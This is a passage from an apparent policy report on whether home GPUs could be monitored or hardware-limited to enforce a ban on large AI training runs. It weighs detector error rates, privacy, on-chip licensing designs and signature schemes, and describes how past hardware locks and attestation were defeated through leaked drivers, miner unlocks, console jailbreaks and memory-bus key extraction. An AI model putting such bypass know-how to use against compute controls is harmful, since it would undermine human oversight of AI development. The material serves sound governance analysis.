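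The available evidence suggests that many errors persist. When Rahman and Tajdari lengthened their windows from five seconds to two minutes, accuracy stayed between about 98 and 99 percent. It should have risen much more if each extra few seconds had provided an independent chance to get the answer right. Kimpson found a more extreme example when testing two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The version they had trained on disguised runs, to make it harder to fool, flagged every window in which a language model was reading a prompt. Their original version flagged only 2.4 percent of those windows but completely missed one of Kimpson's hidden training runs.

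A person who often gives long documents to a private chatbot at home could therefore be flagged as an offender day after day. The regulator could add examples of that activity to the classifier's training data, but it would first have to discover that the flags were wrong, probably by investigating some of the people flagged.

### Lawful training and prohibited training

Even a perfect training detector could not by itself identify illegal training, because much training at home is lawful. Students train small models for coursework, and hobbyists adapt image generators to their own drawings. Suppose one million of the 100 million owners do something like this. The detector would flag 1,001,000 machines, including 1,000 used for illegal training.

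One gaming card is too slow to reach the draft treaty's limits within a year, so almost all the AI training that a monitor correctly flagged on home computers would be lawful. But suppose better algorithms led regulators to lower the limit to 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, about a year's work for an RTX 5090. The first four hours of a prohibited run could then look exactly like a student's four-hour project. To tell them apart, the monitor would have to keep a running count of the computation used.

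Adding up the computation flagged as training over time would remove many false positives. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the time windows on a busy machine that did no training, the total would be about 8 × 10^19 FLOP in a year, far below the limit. Someone who played games for three hours a day would stay below the limit even if the classifier flagged every minute of play. The regulator could concentrate on the much smaller number of GPUs that are heavily used almost all the time, such as those of animators, cryptocurrency miners and people who lend their computers to scientific projects.

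This advantage would shrink as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell threefold a year and regulators lowered the limit to match, the limit would equal about 40 days of one card's work after two years and four and a half days after four. By then, the same 3.06 percent error rate would cause a monitor to mistake 11 days of a constantly busy machine's other work for training each year, enough to put it over the limit.

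The regulator would also have to add up compute across devices. One person may own a desktop and a laptop and rent time from a cloud company, and several people may work on one model. Ansari points out that cloud companies' records cover only their own services and leave out computers on their customers' premises. The regulator would therefore need a record of who owns or uses each machine, and some way to tell which people are working together.

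These records could reveal a lot about users even if they contained only hardware readings. Rahman and Tajdari describe their counters as privacy-preserving because they expose no model, training data or program code, but patterns of use are personal too. Son (2025), in *Side-channel Inference of User Activities in AR/VR Using GPU Profiling*, identified which app was running on a virtual- or augmented-reality headset with more than 99 percent accuracy, using GPU readings taken about once a second. *EyeSpy* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPU measurements revealed which websites people visited and the timing of their keystrokes in password fields. Keystroke timing requires much more frequent readings than the nine counters provided, but a months-long record at one reading a second could still show when someone was at home, when they slept and which programs they used. *Privacy-Preserving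 Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (2025), which describes a system for collecting such readings from users' GPUs, treats this as a problem that needs its own safeguards.

A compute total also gives no information about the model. The draft treaty has different limits for training a new model and for modifying an existing one, and the hardware readings may look the same in both cases. The readings do not even prove that the process produced a model. Kimpson's detector flagged every window of a run that did all the calculations for training but discarded the updates.

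To settle these questions, an inspector would have to look at the training script, the starting model and perhaps the data. The script would show how large the model was and how long the owner meant to train it. The data could be far more sensitive, since someone who wants a model to write in their own style might train it on years of private messages, and a doctor or lawyer might use confidential files. Programmers and scientists would have to show the government unfinished work to prove it was harmless.

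The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has described a more thorough system for data centres in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. It would collect evidence identifying each forward pass, the hardware that ran it and when it ran. This could distinguish inference from training and check that an operator runs only approved models. The design also calls for physical monitoring, isolation from outside networks and repeating calculations on other trusted computers, none of which would be easy to arrange in a home.

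Monitoring at that level would cover the use of models as well as their training. This could be useful because, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training*, existing legal thresholds ignore inference, even though a model can gain ability by doing more calculation each time someone uses it. Ansari also warns that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs. On a home computer, a complete record could include every question its owner asked a private chatbot.

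## Could the limit be built into chips so that nothing is reported?

A chip that could not do prohibited training would not need to keep records about its owner. Without reports, nobody could misread one and accuse an innocent person. But the chip would limit what people could do with their computers. Researchers have suggested chips that are slow at the arithmetic used in training, have little memory, exchange data slowly with other chips, or stop after a set amount of work. Some of these designs would still report a little, because the chip has to request permission from outside to keep running.

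### Slowing the arithmetic

Training uses no special operation that a chip designer could leave out. When a layer multiplies a table of inputs, X, by a table of parameters, W, in the forward pass, the backward pass calculates Xᵀ × G and G × Wᵀ. Here G is a table of how the error depends on the layer's output, and ᵀ means that a table's rows and columns are swapped. All three calculations are multiplications of tables, which physics simulations and image processing also use.

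A designer could try to slow training without slowing inference, which can tolerate less precise sums. Training software usually multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds up the results in 32 bits, because rounding errors could otherwise swamp small adjustments to the model. Nvidia's recent gaming cards already run at half speed when they add in 32 bits, a restriction its workstation cards don't have. But programmers can work around such limits. When DeepSeek's engineers trained V3, their chips added up 8-bit products too roughly, so the engineers regularly moved the running totals to more precise parts of the chip.

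Nvidia has also slowed cards to comply with American export rules. In China it sold the RTX 5090 D, a version of the RTX 5090 with a 29 percent lower rating for AI work and almost the same performance in games. A chip can therefore be worse at AI without being noticeably worse at games, but this reduction was small. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would make up for it in about four months.

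Much larger reductions would affect games. An RTX 5090 gets its speed in AI from units that do little except multiply tables of numbers. If Nvidia disabled them all, the ordinary cores that draw the graphics could still do about 105 trillion operations a second by Nvidia's figures, half the speed this report has assumed for training. Threefold yearly progress would make up for that loss in eight months. Slowing training tenfold would require slowing the ordinary cores too, which is a serious difficulty for Plan A's idea of consumer chips that cannot train AI.

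### Limiting memory and links

Limiting a graphics card's memory would restrict training more than inference. A standard training set-up needs 16 bytes per parameter, so a card with 8 gigabytes could train a model of at most 500 million parameters, but it could run a compressed model of up to 16 billion parameters. However, some new games already need more than 8 gigabytes at high settings, and the usual memory-saving techniques would help a determined trainer get round the limit.

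Designers could also favour inference by keeping a chip's memory fast and making its arithmetic slow. A chip that generates text one token at a time spends most of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. The H20, a data-centre chip that Nvidia designed for China, has about 15 percent of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic but moves data to and from memory faster, so it is good for generating text despite being poor for training. A gaming card built this way would be poor at games, unless the designers slowed only the units that multiply matrices.

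Limits on chip-to-chip links would barely affect households, since most gaming computers have one GPU. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, suggested in 2024 that chips might exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips. This could stop someone from assembling a large cluster out of many small purchases, but it would not restrict a single card. It also would not affect volunteers linked by home internet connections, which are already far slower than any limit a designer would choose.

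Slow links between chips have not prevented large training runs, even in data centres. Nvidia cut the H800's link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of these chips. Its engineers arranged the work so that the chips exchanged data while calculating.

### An allowance that runs out

A FLOP meter could enforce a limit privately if it stopped the chip instead of reporting the total. But it would also count the computation used by games. If regulators had lowered the limit to four and a half days of one card's work, as in the earlier example of threefold progress over four years, someone who played games for three hours a day might use up the allowance in five weeks.

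A daily allowance would be more practical. If each card could do three hours of full-speed work a day, a training run would take eight times as long, and most gamers would not notice. The chip would need a clock that its owner could not set forward. The limit would also slow down animators and scientists who run jobs overnight, and anyone could make up the lost time by buying eight cards.

For more control, an authority could refill the allowance. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a chip with thousands of small "security blocks", each responsible for a simple but essential job such as routing data:

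1. The block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
2. The block generates a random nonce, which the owner sends to an authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip no longer works properly.

The chip stops by default because no "off" signal could reliably reach a hidden chip with no internet connection. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5 percent of an H100. Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware version, which manufacturers could introduce sooner because it uses security hardware already in chips. But a skilled attacker might defeat that version at a single point. To defeat the newer design, the attacker would have to disable most of the blocks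 without damaging the circuits around them.

Petrie aims to stop a secret project with perhaps a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A hobbyist needs to unlock only one, but would be unlikely to manage the thousands of microscopic edits involved. The greater danger in homes would be a design flaw that software could exploit, because one person could find it and everyone else could download the exploit. Petrie suggests using several independently designed kinds of block, so that an attacker would need to find a different flaw in each.

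The design is also less suited to homes because many people switch their computers off every night, while data centres leave their chips on. Switching off resets the allowance to zero, so these people would need a new licence each morning, and anyone who restarted a computer without an internet connection would be unable to use its GPU. In one variant, each licence permanently uses up a tiny piece of memory. About 2,000 pieces would last five years at one licence a day, but less than two years if the computer were restarted three times a day.

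The table compares the burden these controls would place on an ordinary owner. The last row covers a different approach, a chip that runs only approved programs.

| Control | Games | Science and graphics | Running AI models at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower multiplication of tables | Worse AI-assisted graphics | Slower simulations and rendering in programs that use it | Slower reading of long prompts, little change in writing replies |
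| Less memory | Less detail in demanding games | Large scenes and datasets no longer fit | Only smaller models fit |
| Slower links | Almost nothing | Slower jobs on several cards | Slower use of models too big for one card |
| Daily allowance | Nothing for most players | Overnight jobs stop early | Nothing for light use |
| Expiring licence | No play after an offline restart | Long jobs fail if the licence service does | No offline use after a restart |
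| Approved programs only | Delays for small developers | Researchers need approval for their own code | A narrower choice of software |

### Could a chip refuse dangerous code?

Some people who favour a halt to AI development think hardware could solve the problem without surveillance. They expect decades of warning before an ordinary computer can train a dangerous model, provided that governments restrict research into better algorithms and, if necessary, stop the development of faster chips. Engineers could use that time to build computers that keep their owners' work private but will not run dangerous code. A simple version would require AI chips costing more than about $1,000 to run only programs with an approved signature. Supporters point out that iPhones and games consoles already work roughly this way, and that most owners don't mind.

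The restrictions on research determine whether there would be decades of warning. On-chip controls might take up to eight years to reach most AI chips. At the slowest published rate of progress, it would take 22 years before one gaming card could match a 10^26 FLOP training run, which would leave plenty of time. At the threefold rate, it would take just under ten years, which would not leave much. A sudden breakthrough in training methods could leave no time.

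The price threshold would also exempt cards such as Nvidia's RTX 5080, which launched at $999 in 2025 and has a little over half the RTX 5090's speed for training. A fixed threshold would exempt faster cards every year.

The harder problem is defining dangerous code. Whether a model is dangerous depends on its size, its data and what people do with it, but the chip's circuits only process numbers. The same program could train a model to predict the weather or to design a virus. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no general method can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect detector of dangerous programs, even if regulators could agree on a definition. A useful filter is still possible, because it can make mistakes or reject anything it cannot analyse.

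Approving programs in advance avoids the need to recognise danger, but it has the same weakness as attestation, because web browsers, PyTorch and many other programs run code that someone else supplies. The regulator would have to reject these programs or restrict what they could do. A short list of approved software works for consoles because few people buy one to write their own programs, and those who want to can buy a PC. Under a compute limit enforced this way, PCs would have the same restriction.

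I think requiring signed code could work for specialised AI chips in businesses that run a few known programs. On general-purpose home computers, the requirement would either stop people from programming their GPUs freely or leave an easy way to train models.

### Who could authorise use?

As with attestation keys, the manufacturer would be the easiest choice to issue licences, but its own government could order it to refuse them to a foreign country or a political opponent. A state regulator would at least have a public mandate, though it could abuse the same power. Petrie leaves the choice open, naming domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as possibilities, and suggests requiring several parties to sign licences.

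The number of signatures required also determines who can switch the chips off. If chips need k of n possible signatures, any n − k + 1 parties can stop them by refusing to sign. For example, if chips need two of three signatures, any two parties can stop them. If the United States and China both had to sign, either could disable the other's computers.

In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed that industrial-scale AI hardware should need a weekly signature from each of three international bodies to keep running. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. If AI became dangerous, any one of them could refuse to sign, cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two while the world prepared.

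Buterin explicitly leaves out consumer hardware, but his proposal would be valuable in homes because the same signatures would work on every device. The signatories could not switch off one dissident's computer while leaving everyone else's running. Computers could also receive the signatures by broadcast, without revealing that they were in use. However, the signatories could not punish a single offender, because they could only stop all the chips covered by the scheme at once.

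Without a fresh nonce from each chip, owners could also save signatures for later. A chip could refuse to accept the same week's signatures twice, but someone who left a new card unused for a year and saved 52 sets might be able to run it for a year after a shutdown. Petrie's nonces prevent this, but they require a request from every chip. Petrie also suggests that later versions could license only particular models or workloads and record what the chip had done. That would bring back much of the monitoring that built-in limits are meant to avoid.

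### Banknotes, guns and ages

Some everyday machines already block certain jobs. Many colour copiers will not copy a banknote marked with a particular pattern of small rings, and Adobe acknowledged in 2004 that its image editor Photoshop contained software to detect banknotes. The central banks behind that software say that companies adopt it voluntarily and that it cannot track users. Some colour laser printers also print tiny yellow dots across each page. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded the dots from one Xerox model and found that they encoded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

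Banknotes are relatively easy to detect because central banks can add a mark for machines to find, but nobody can make illegal training carry such a mark. Missing a few forged notes also does little harm, while supporters of a compute limit fear that a single training run could be catastrophic.

Blocking 3D-printed guns is a closer comparison. In early 2026, politicians in several American states, including New York, Washington and California, proposed requiring 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. Software would have to work out what the object is from the list of movements sent to the printer. Many gun parts look like ordinary tubes, springs and brackets, and a user could change a shape slightly or print it in pieces to avoid detection. Many hobby printers also run open-source firmware that their owners can replace. Recognising a dangerous model from the arithmetic used to train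 it would be even harder, because the arithmetic has no shape to compare with a forbidden design.

California's AB 1043, signed in October 2025, also places a requirement on operating systems in general. Starting in 2027, they must ask for a user's age or date of birth when someone sets up an account, and apps can then request the user's age bracket. The law relies on whatever age the account holder enters, so it is much weaker than a compute limit would need to be. But it shows that a state can place a technical requirement on nearly every new personal computer, including those running operating systems written by volunteers.

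### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's objections

The Chip Security Act, the main American proposal for controls on AI chips, concerns exports and relies on reporting. It is meant to stop smuggling to China. Exporters would have to use security measures that might include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The office expects the work to require only ten more officials, while the earlier example of home monitoring required 14,000 inspectors.

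A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's version gives the government a year to require the first security measures, up from 180 days in the original. Stronger measures might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill passes. In November, lawmakers were negotiating over whether to add the bill to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip-export measures to the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

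The original bill also left room for remote kill switches, according to a press report in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. Nvidia strongly opposes them, arguing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in switch would create a single point of failure and help hackers. It notes that its GPUs are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as games consoles. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It says "find my phone" is different because the phone's owner chooses to use it.

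Petrie's design partly addresses this. It uses thousands of blocks, so there is no single circuit to attack, and the chip stores only a public key, so there is no secret to steal from it. But the authoriser's private keys would still be an attractive target, and a failure of the licence service could stop hospital scanners as well as illegal training. Shared keys and separate keys for different batches of chips would reduce the damage but not remove the danger. Nvidia's point about consent applies to any compulsory limit, because owners could not be allowed to override it.

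Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the American government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for investigators. The company says flaws in the chip could have let attackers tamper with the system. The best-known flaw, which the researcher Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. A compute limit built into chips could likewise create risks for honest users and still fail to stop people who want to evade it.

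Infeasibility seems a weaker objection, at least to tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

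Nvidia has since made tracking compulsory for some customers without waiting for the law. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia GPUs must now use the company's Fleet Intelligence software to show where each GPU is. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Three days after the announcement, chief executive Jensen Huang told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

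## How long have usage limits on consumer hardware held?

In February 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming cards designed to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at half speed, the closest precedent for a training limit on home GPUs. Within three weeks Nvidia itself released software that partly undid the limit, and after about 14 months miners could recover nearly all the lost speed. Some other locks on consumer devices have lasted much longer. Microsoft's Xbox One console, for example, kept out pirated games for more than ten years.

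### Nvidia's cryptomining limiter

Ethereum miners earned money by repeating one calculation as fast as possible, and gaming cards were good at it. By early 2021 miners were buying so many cards that gamers had trouble finding any. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced Nvidia's response on 18 February. The driver for the new RTX 3060 would recognise Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about 50 percent, and Nvidia would sell miners a separate line of cards that could not display graphics. The RTX 3060 went on sale a week later.

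Nvidia had an easier task than a compute regulator would have, because Ethereum mining used a single, publicly known algorithm. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* agreed that mining was easy to detect but predicted that the limit would not last. The limit was in the driver, so if anyone removed it from one version, every RTX 3060 owner could install that version.

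Nobody had to break the RTX 3060's mining limiter. In March 2021, Nvidia gave developers a test driver that accidentally left out part of it. The card accepted the driver because it had a genuine Nvidia signature, according to Smith (2021) in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, which did not expire. The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of its other checks still worked.

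Nvidia then extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, according to Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. In August 2021 the mining program NBMiner restored up to 70 percent of the original speed on the limited cards, according to Liu's *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter*. On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash said it could remove the limit completely on some cards, The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reports. Later that month NiceHash recovered 90 percent of the original speed on the two cards with the third and newest version of the limiter, both released earlier that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

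Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022. About a month later, Nvidia removed its mining limiter from its drivers without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested an RTX 3080 Ti with the old and new drivers, and its mining speed rose from 75 million to over 103 million guesses a second. The article adds that miners could already mine some other currencies at full speed while the limiter was in place.

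Calling the limiter "mostly meaningless" is perhaps a little harsh, because many miners had to work at reduced speed for over a year while cards were scarce. But the reward for breaking it happened to disappear soon after miners succeeded. The reward for breaking a training limit would probably grow, since better algorithms would let the same card train more capable models each year. A limit that only halved the speed would also do little to prevent training, because the owner could run the job for twice as long.

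Nvidia may since have tried something closer to a training limit. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* relays a forum user's claim that the Chinese version of the RTX 5090 locked itself about three seconds into certain workloads. Nvidia locked a later version's AI speed in firmware and cut its memory to 24 gigabytes, according to Jon Peddie Research. China then banned that card, so fewer owners may try to break its lock than tried to break the mining limiter.

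### Discs, phones and consoles

The table gives the time from a product's release to the first major public break. These times are a rough guide, because some breaks worked only on certain models or software versions, and people may have found others earlier and kept them secret.

| Lock | Time to first major public break | Could the maker repair devices already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption | About three years (1996 to 1999) | No |
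| iPhone | A few weeks (2007), then many more breaks | Usually |
| PlayStation 3 | Nearly four years (2006 to 2010) | Partly |
| Xbox One | More than ten years (from 2013) | Usually |
| Nintendo Switch | 13 months (2017 to 2018) | No, only new consoles |
| Nintendo Switch 2 | 16 months (2025 to 2026) | Yes |

DVD encryption failed permanently in October 1999, when programmers released a small program that anyone could download and use to decrypt films. The film industry could not switch to stronger encryption, because the players already in people's homes would not have been able to play the new discs. Nintendo had a similar problem with the first Switch when researchers found a flaw in code that was permanently built into its chip. Nintendo corrected the chip in new consoles but could not fix the millions it had already sold.

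The Switch 2 shows how much updates can help. In October 2026 a hacker released the first jailbreak for it that needed no extra hardware, as Harper (2026) reports in *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip*. A jailbreak lets the owner run software that the manufacturer has blocked. Nintendo fixed the flaw behind it on 10 November, less than three weeks later, according to Walker (2026) in *Nintendo Shuts Down Switch 2 Jailbreak, Sending Hackers Back To Square One*. My Nintendo News' *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak exploit has been patched in new system update* (2026) cites a modder who says that copying and modifying games will be impossible again. But the fix only works on consoles whose owners install it.

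Most players install updates, because they want to play online and buy new games. *Drama Around A PS5 Exploit, AI-Coding, Linux, And GTA 6* (Zwiezen, 2026) describes how TheFlow, a well-known PlayStation 5 hacker, planned a release around this. TheFlow had found a flaw that would let people run Linux on newer consoles, but expected Sony to fix it as soon as the company learned about it. Players will have to buy *Grand Theft Auto VI* from Sony's online store, which requires the latest firmware, so TheFlow wanted to keep the flaw secret until people had bought the game.

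Manufacturers can also reduce the reward for breaking a lock. On the Xbox One, Microsoft let owners pay a small fee to run their own programs in a separate mode, so hobbyists uninterested in piracy had less reason to attack the rest of the console. Sony originally let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux, then removed the option in April 2010. Hackers who presented a serious break that December argued that the Linux option had helped the console's protections last as long as they did. The example is only suggestive, because another hacker had already used the Linux option to attack them.

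Legal penalties have not been enough to protect these locks. *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation* (Hawking, 2026) explains that American law prohibits jailbreaking a console, although it has exemptions for phones and smart TVs. Hackers have still kept releasing console jailbreaks.

### Would a training limit be easier to protect?

A training limit would have one advantage over the mining limiter. Most gamers don't want to train an AI model and would gain nothing from unlocking their cards, whereas miners made money from every card they unlocked. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 at full speed earned about $5 a day in profit, so the limiter could cost someone with 1,000 cards thousands of dollars a day.

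This advantage would depend on how much lawful work the limit blocked. If students and hobbyists could still train small models, few people with the right skills would have a strong reason to break it. If the limit stopped all training, or slowed scientific work and graphics, many programmers would have a legitimate grievance, and any tool they published to bypass it would also work for someone planning a prohibited run.

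Updates and online services would help a regulator less than they help Sony or Nintendo. A player who refuses updates loses access to new games, but someone training a model can copy the data onto the computer and keep the old driver for as long as the card works. That person could also buy a second card for games.

The design of the limit would also affect how far a break could spread. Every owner can exploit the same driver flaw at once, but an attack that requires careful work on each chip, such as a physical attack on Petrie's licensing blocks, would spread slowly.

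A training limit would also have to last longer than most of these locks did. The PlayStation 3's lasted about four years. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after four years a card sold today could do work that now takes 81 of them.

### Attestation and physical access

Remote attestation has also failed on server hardware built to be more secure than a home computer. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed that, with physical access, they could obtain the secret keys that Intel and AMD systems use to sign attestation reports. They could then defeat the attestation of Nvidia GPUs, which relies on those systems. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

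The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any fixes. But in December 2025 AMD released fixes for a different flaw that also required physical access to exploit, even though its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as out of scope too.

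The companies' position makes some sense for data centres, which can control physical access to their machines, but not for home computers. The chipmakers could try to design hardware that resists tampering by its owner, but they do not currently claim that their attestation does.

A stolen key would be less useful to the public than a broken driver. If thousands of people used the same key, a regulator could notice the duplicate reports and revoke the key, but one person using it on one machine would be much harder to catch.

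Tom's Hardware reports that in 2026 researchers found a flaw in AMD's server systems that let a dishonest cloud company forge attestation reports without physical access to the hardware.

### How AI changes the contest

Breaking a lock usually begins with working out how the protected software operates, and AI has made this much faster. Hobbyists used to spend years reconstructing the source code of a moderately sized game from the finished program. On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev, a website where they shared this work, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). Its administrator wrote that anyone with an AI subscription could now produce a basic version of a game for another platform. Good results still took guidance, human input and code review.

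Reconstructing a game is easier than breaking a well-designed lock. The game's code contains everything an AI agent needs, and the agent can test its reconstruction against the original program as often as it likes. Reading a lock's code may reveal no flaw, and a secret key inside a chip does not appear in the code. AI is therefore most dangerous to limits that depend on nobody understanding how they work, as Nvidia's mining limiter partly did.

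AI is also helping people find flaws in locks. Harper reports that the hacker who broke the Switch 2 had help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On the PlayStation 5, a hacker called Jordy used AI to find a flaw that another hacker, TheFlow, was keeping secret, and a third hacker soon found it too. TheFlow quit, complaining that newcomers were "writing hacks they don't even understand". Hawking suspects that AI also contributed to another PlayStation 5 jailbreak, which worked on firmware only about two months old, but there is no proof. He says ordinary users cannot yet find such flaws themselves.

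However, AI can also help manufacturers fix flaws. Jordy reported the AI-assisted discovery to Sony through a site that pays people for reporting security problems, so Sony will probably fix the flaw. Manufacturers can also use AI to search their own designs for flaws before selling a product, and they have source code and circuit plans that outsiders don't have.

The wider record for 2026 shows both effects. By mid-November, people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More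 Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Many other fixes arrive slowly. VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public list of flaws its AI had found, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

Faster discovery of flaws should therefore help defenders most where they can test a design thoroughly before release or update it afterwards. It helps attackers most with hardware already in people's homes, especially if the flaw is in a part of the chip that no update can change. Banning new training would not remove this problem, because people could still look for flaws with AI models they had already downloaded.

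### When 1 percent is too many

A limiter that worked on 99 percent of gaming cards would have met Nvidia's aim in 2021, which was to make the cards a poor purchase for miners. A console maker could also accept that success rate, because nearly all players would still have to buy their games.

A limiter that fails on only 1 percent of cards could still be almost worthless for enforcing a ban on dangerous training. If there are 100 million home GPUs, 1 percent is one million unlocked cards. People who want to do prohibited training have the strongest reason to unlock their cards, so they would be overrepresented among the owners of that million. If there were 1,000 such people, they could all be in that group, and the limiter would have stopped none of them.

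Stopping everyone would be very difficult even if the limiter failed at random. If each of the 1,000 had an independent 1 percent chance of defeating it, about ten would succeed, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 1 in 23,000. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all, the regulator would need to cut each person's chance of success to about 1 in 9,500. The failures would not be independent if someone published a tool that worked on every card.

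Whether ten successes would be acceptable depends on how dangerous each prohibited run is. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, an imperfect limiter that cut the number of runs from 1,000 to ten would lower the total risk from about 9.5 percent to 0.1 percent. But if a single run would probably be catastrophic, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, ten would be far too many.

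## What about computers that cannot or do not report?

About 190 million desktop graphics cards are probably in use, and no manufacturer designed them to report their computation to a regulator. If governments required every new card to have controls that limit training, the old cards would keep working without them, and some of the new ones would never go online or receive an update.

| Kind of computer | Why it sends no trustworthy report | Usefulness for training |
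|---|---|---|
| Made before the requirement | It has no suitable meter or key | Includes the fastest gaming cards now in homes |
| Kept offline | It has no connection | The same as if it were online |
| Running old firmware | The owner has not installed the update that adds the control | The same as an updated card |
| Programmable chip | The owner decides what its circuits do | Slow for its price |
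| Open processor design | The designer left the control out | Depends on who manufactures it |
| Home-made chip | The maker left the control out | None |

Many of these computers have lawful uses. Laboratories and factories keep machines offline for security, and some people have no broadband.

Old firmware matters because a firmware update is the quickest way to add controls to existing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an update could add operating licences to AI chips already in use. Owners can decline updates, so Scher and colleagues suggest combining the licensing update with essential security fixes, though a computer that never goes online needs those fixes less. Scher and colleagues also expect people to bypass remote controls if inspectors don't know where the chips are.

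A computer may also report only some of the time, for example by passing a check and then starting different firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to detect this, including a hardware counter that records firmware changes and randomly timed queries that the chip must answer quickly. All of these methods work only on devices that the authority already knows about.

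### Chips that people design or make themselves

Home-made chips pose little problem for a regulator. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip with about 100 transistors in his parents' garage. The RTX 5090's chip has 92 billion. If hobbyists doubled their transistor count every two years, as the chip industry did for decades, they would need about 60 years to match the RTX 5090's.

Hobbyists can get further by sending a design to a commercial factory, but the cheap services they can use have mostly relied on manufacturing methods from the early 2000s. Intel's Pentium 4 of 2002, made with the same generation of technology, had 55 million transistors, and the RTX 5090 has about 1,700 times as many.

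Open designs are a bigger concern in principle, because anyone can design a processor around RISC-V, a free standard for the instructions a processor understands, and leave out any control a government wants. But a fast version would have to be made in one of the few advanced chip factories, and governments could forbid those factories from making it.

Programmable chips called FPGAs already exist in large numbers. Engineers can rewire them after buying them, so a rule built into ordinary GPUs would not apply to them. This flexibility makes them slower. The Alveo U250, an FPGA accelerator card from 2018, cost several times as much as an RTX 5090 but can do only about 33 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with about 840 trillion for the RTX 5090. Some newer FPGAs include ready-made AI circuits and are much faster, but a regulator could classify those as AI chips.

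### How many cards are already in homes?

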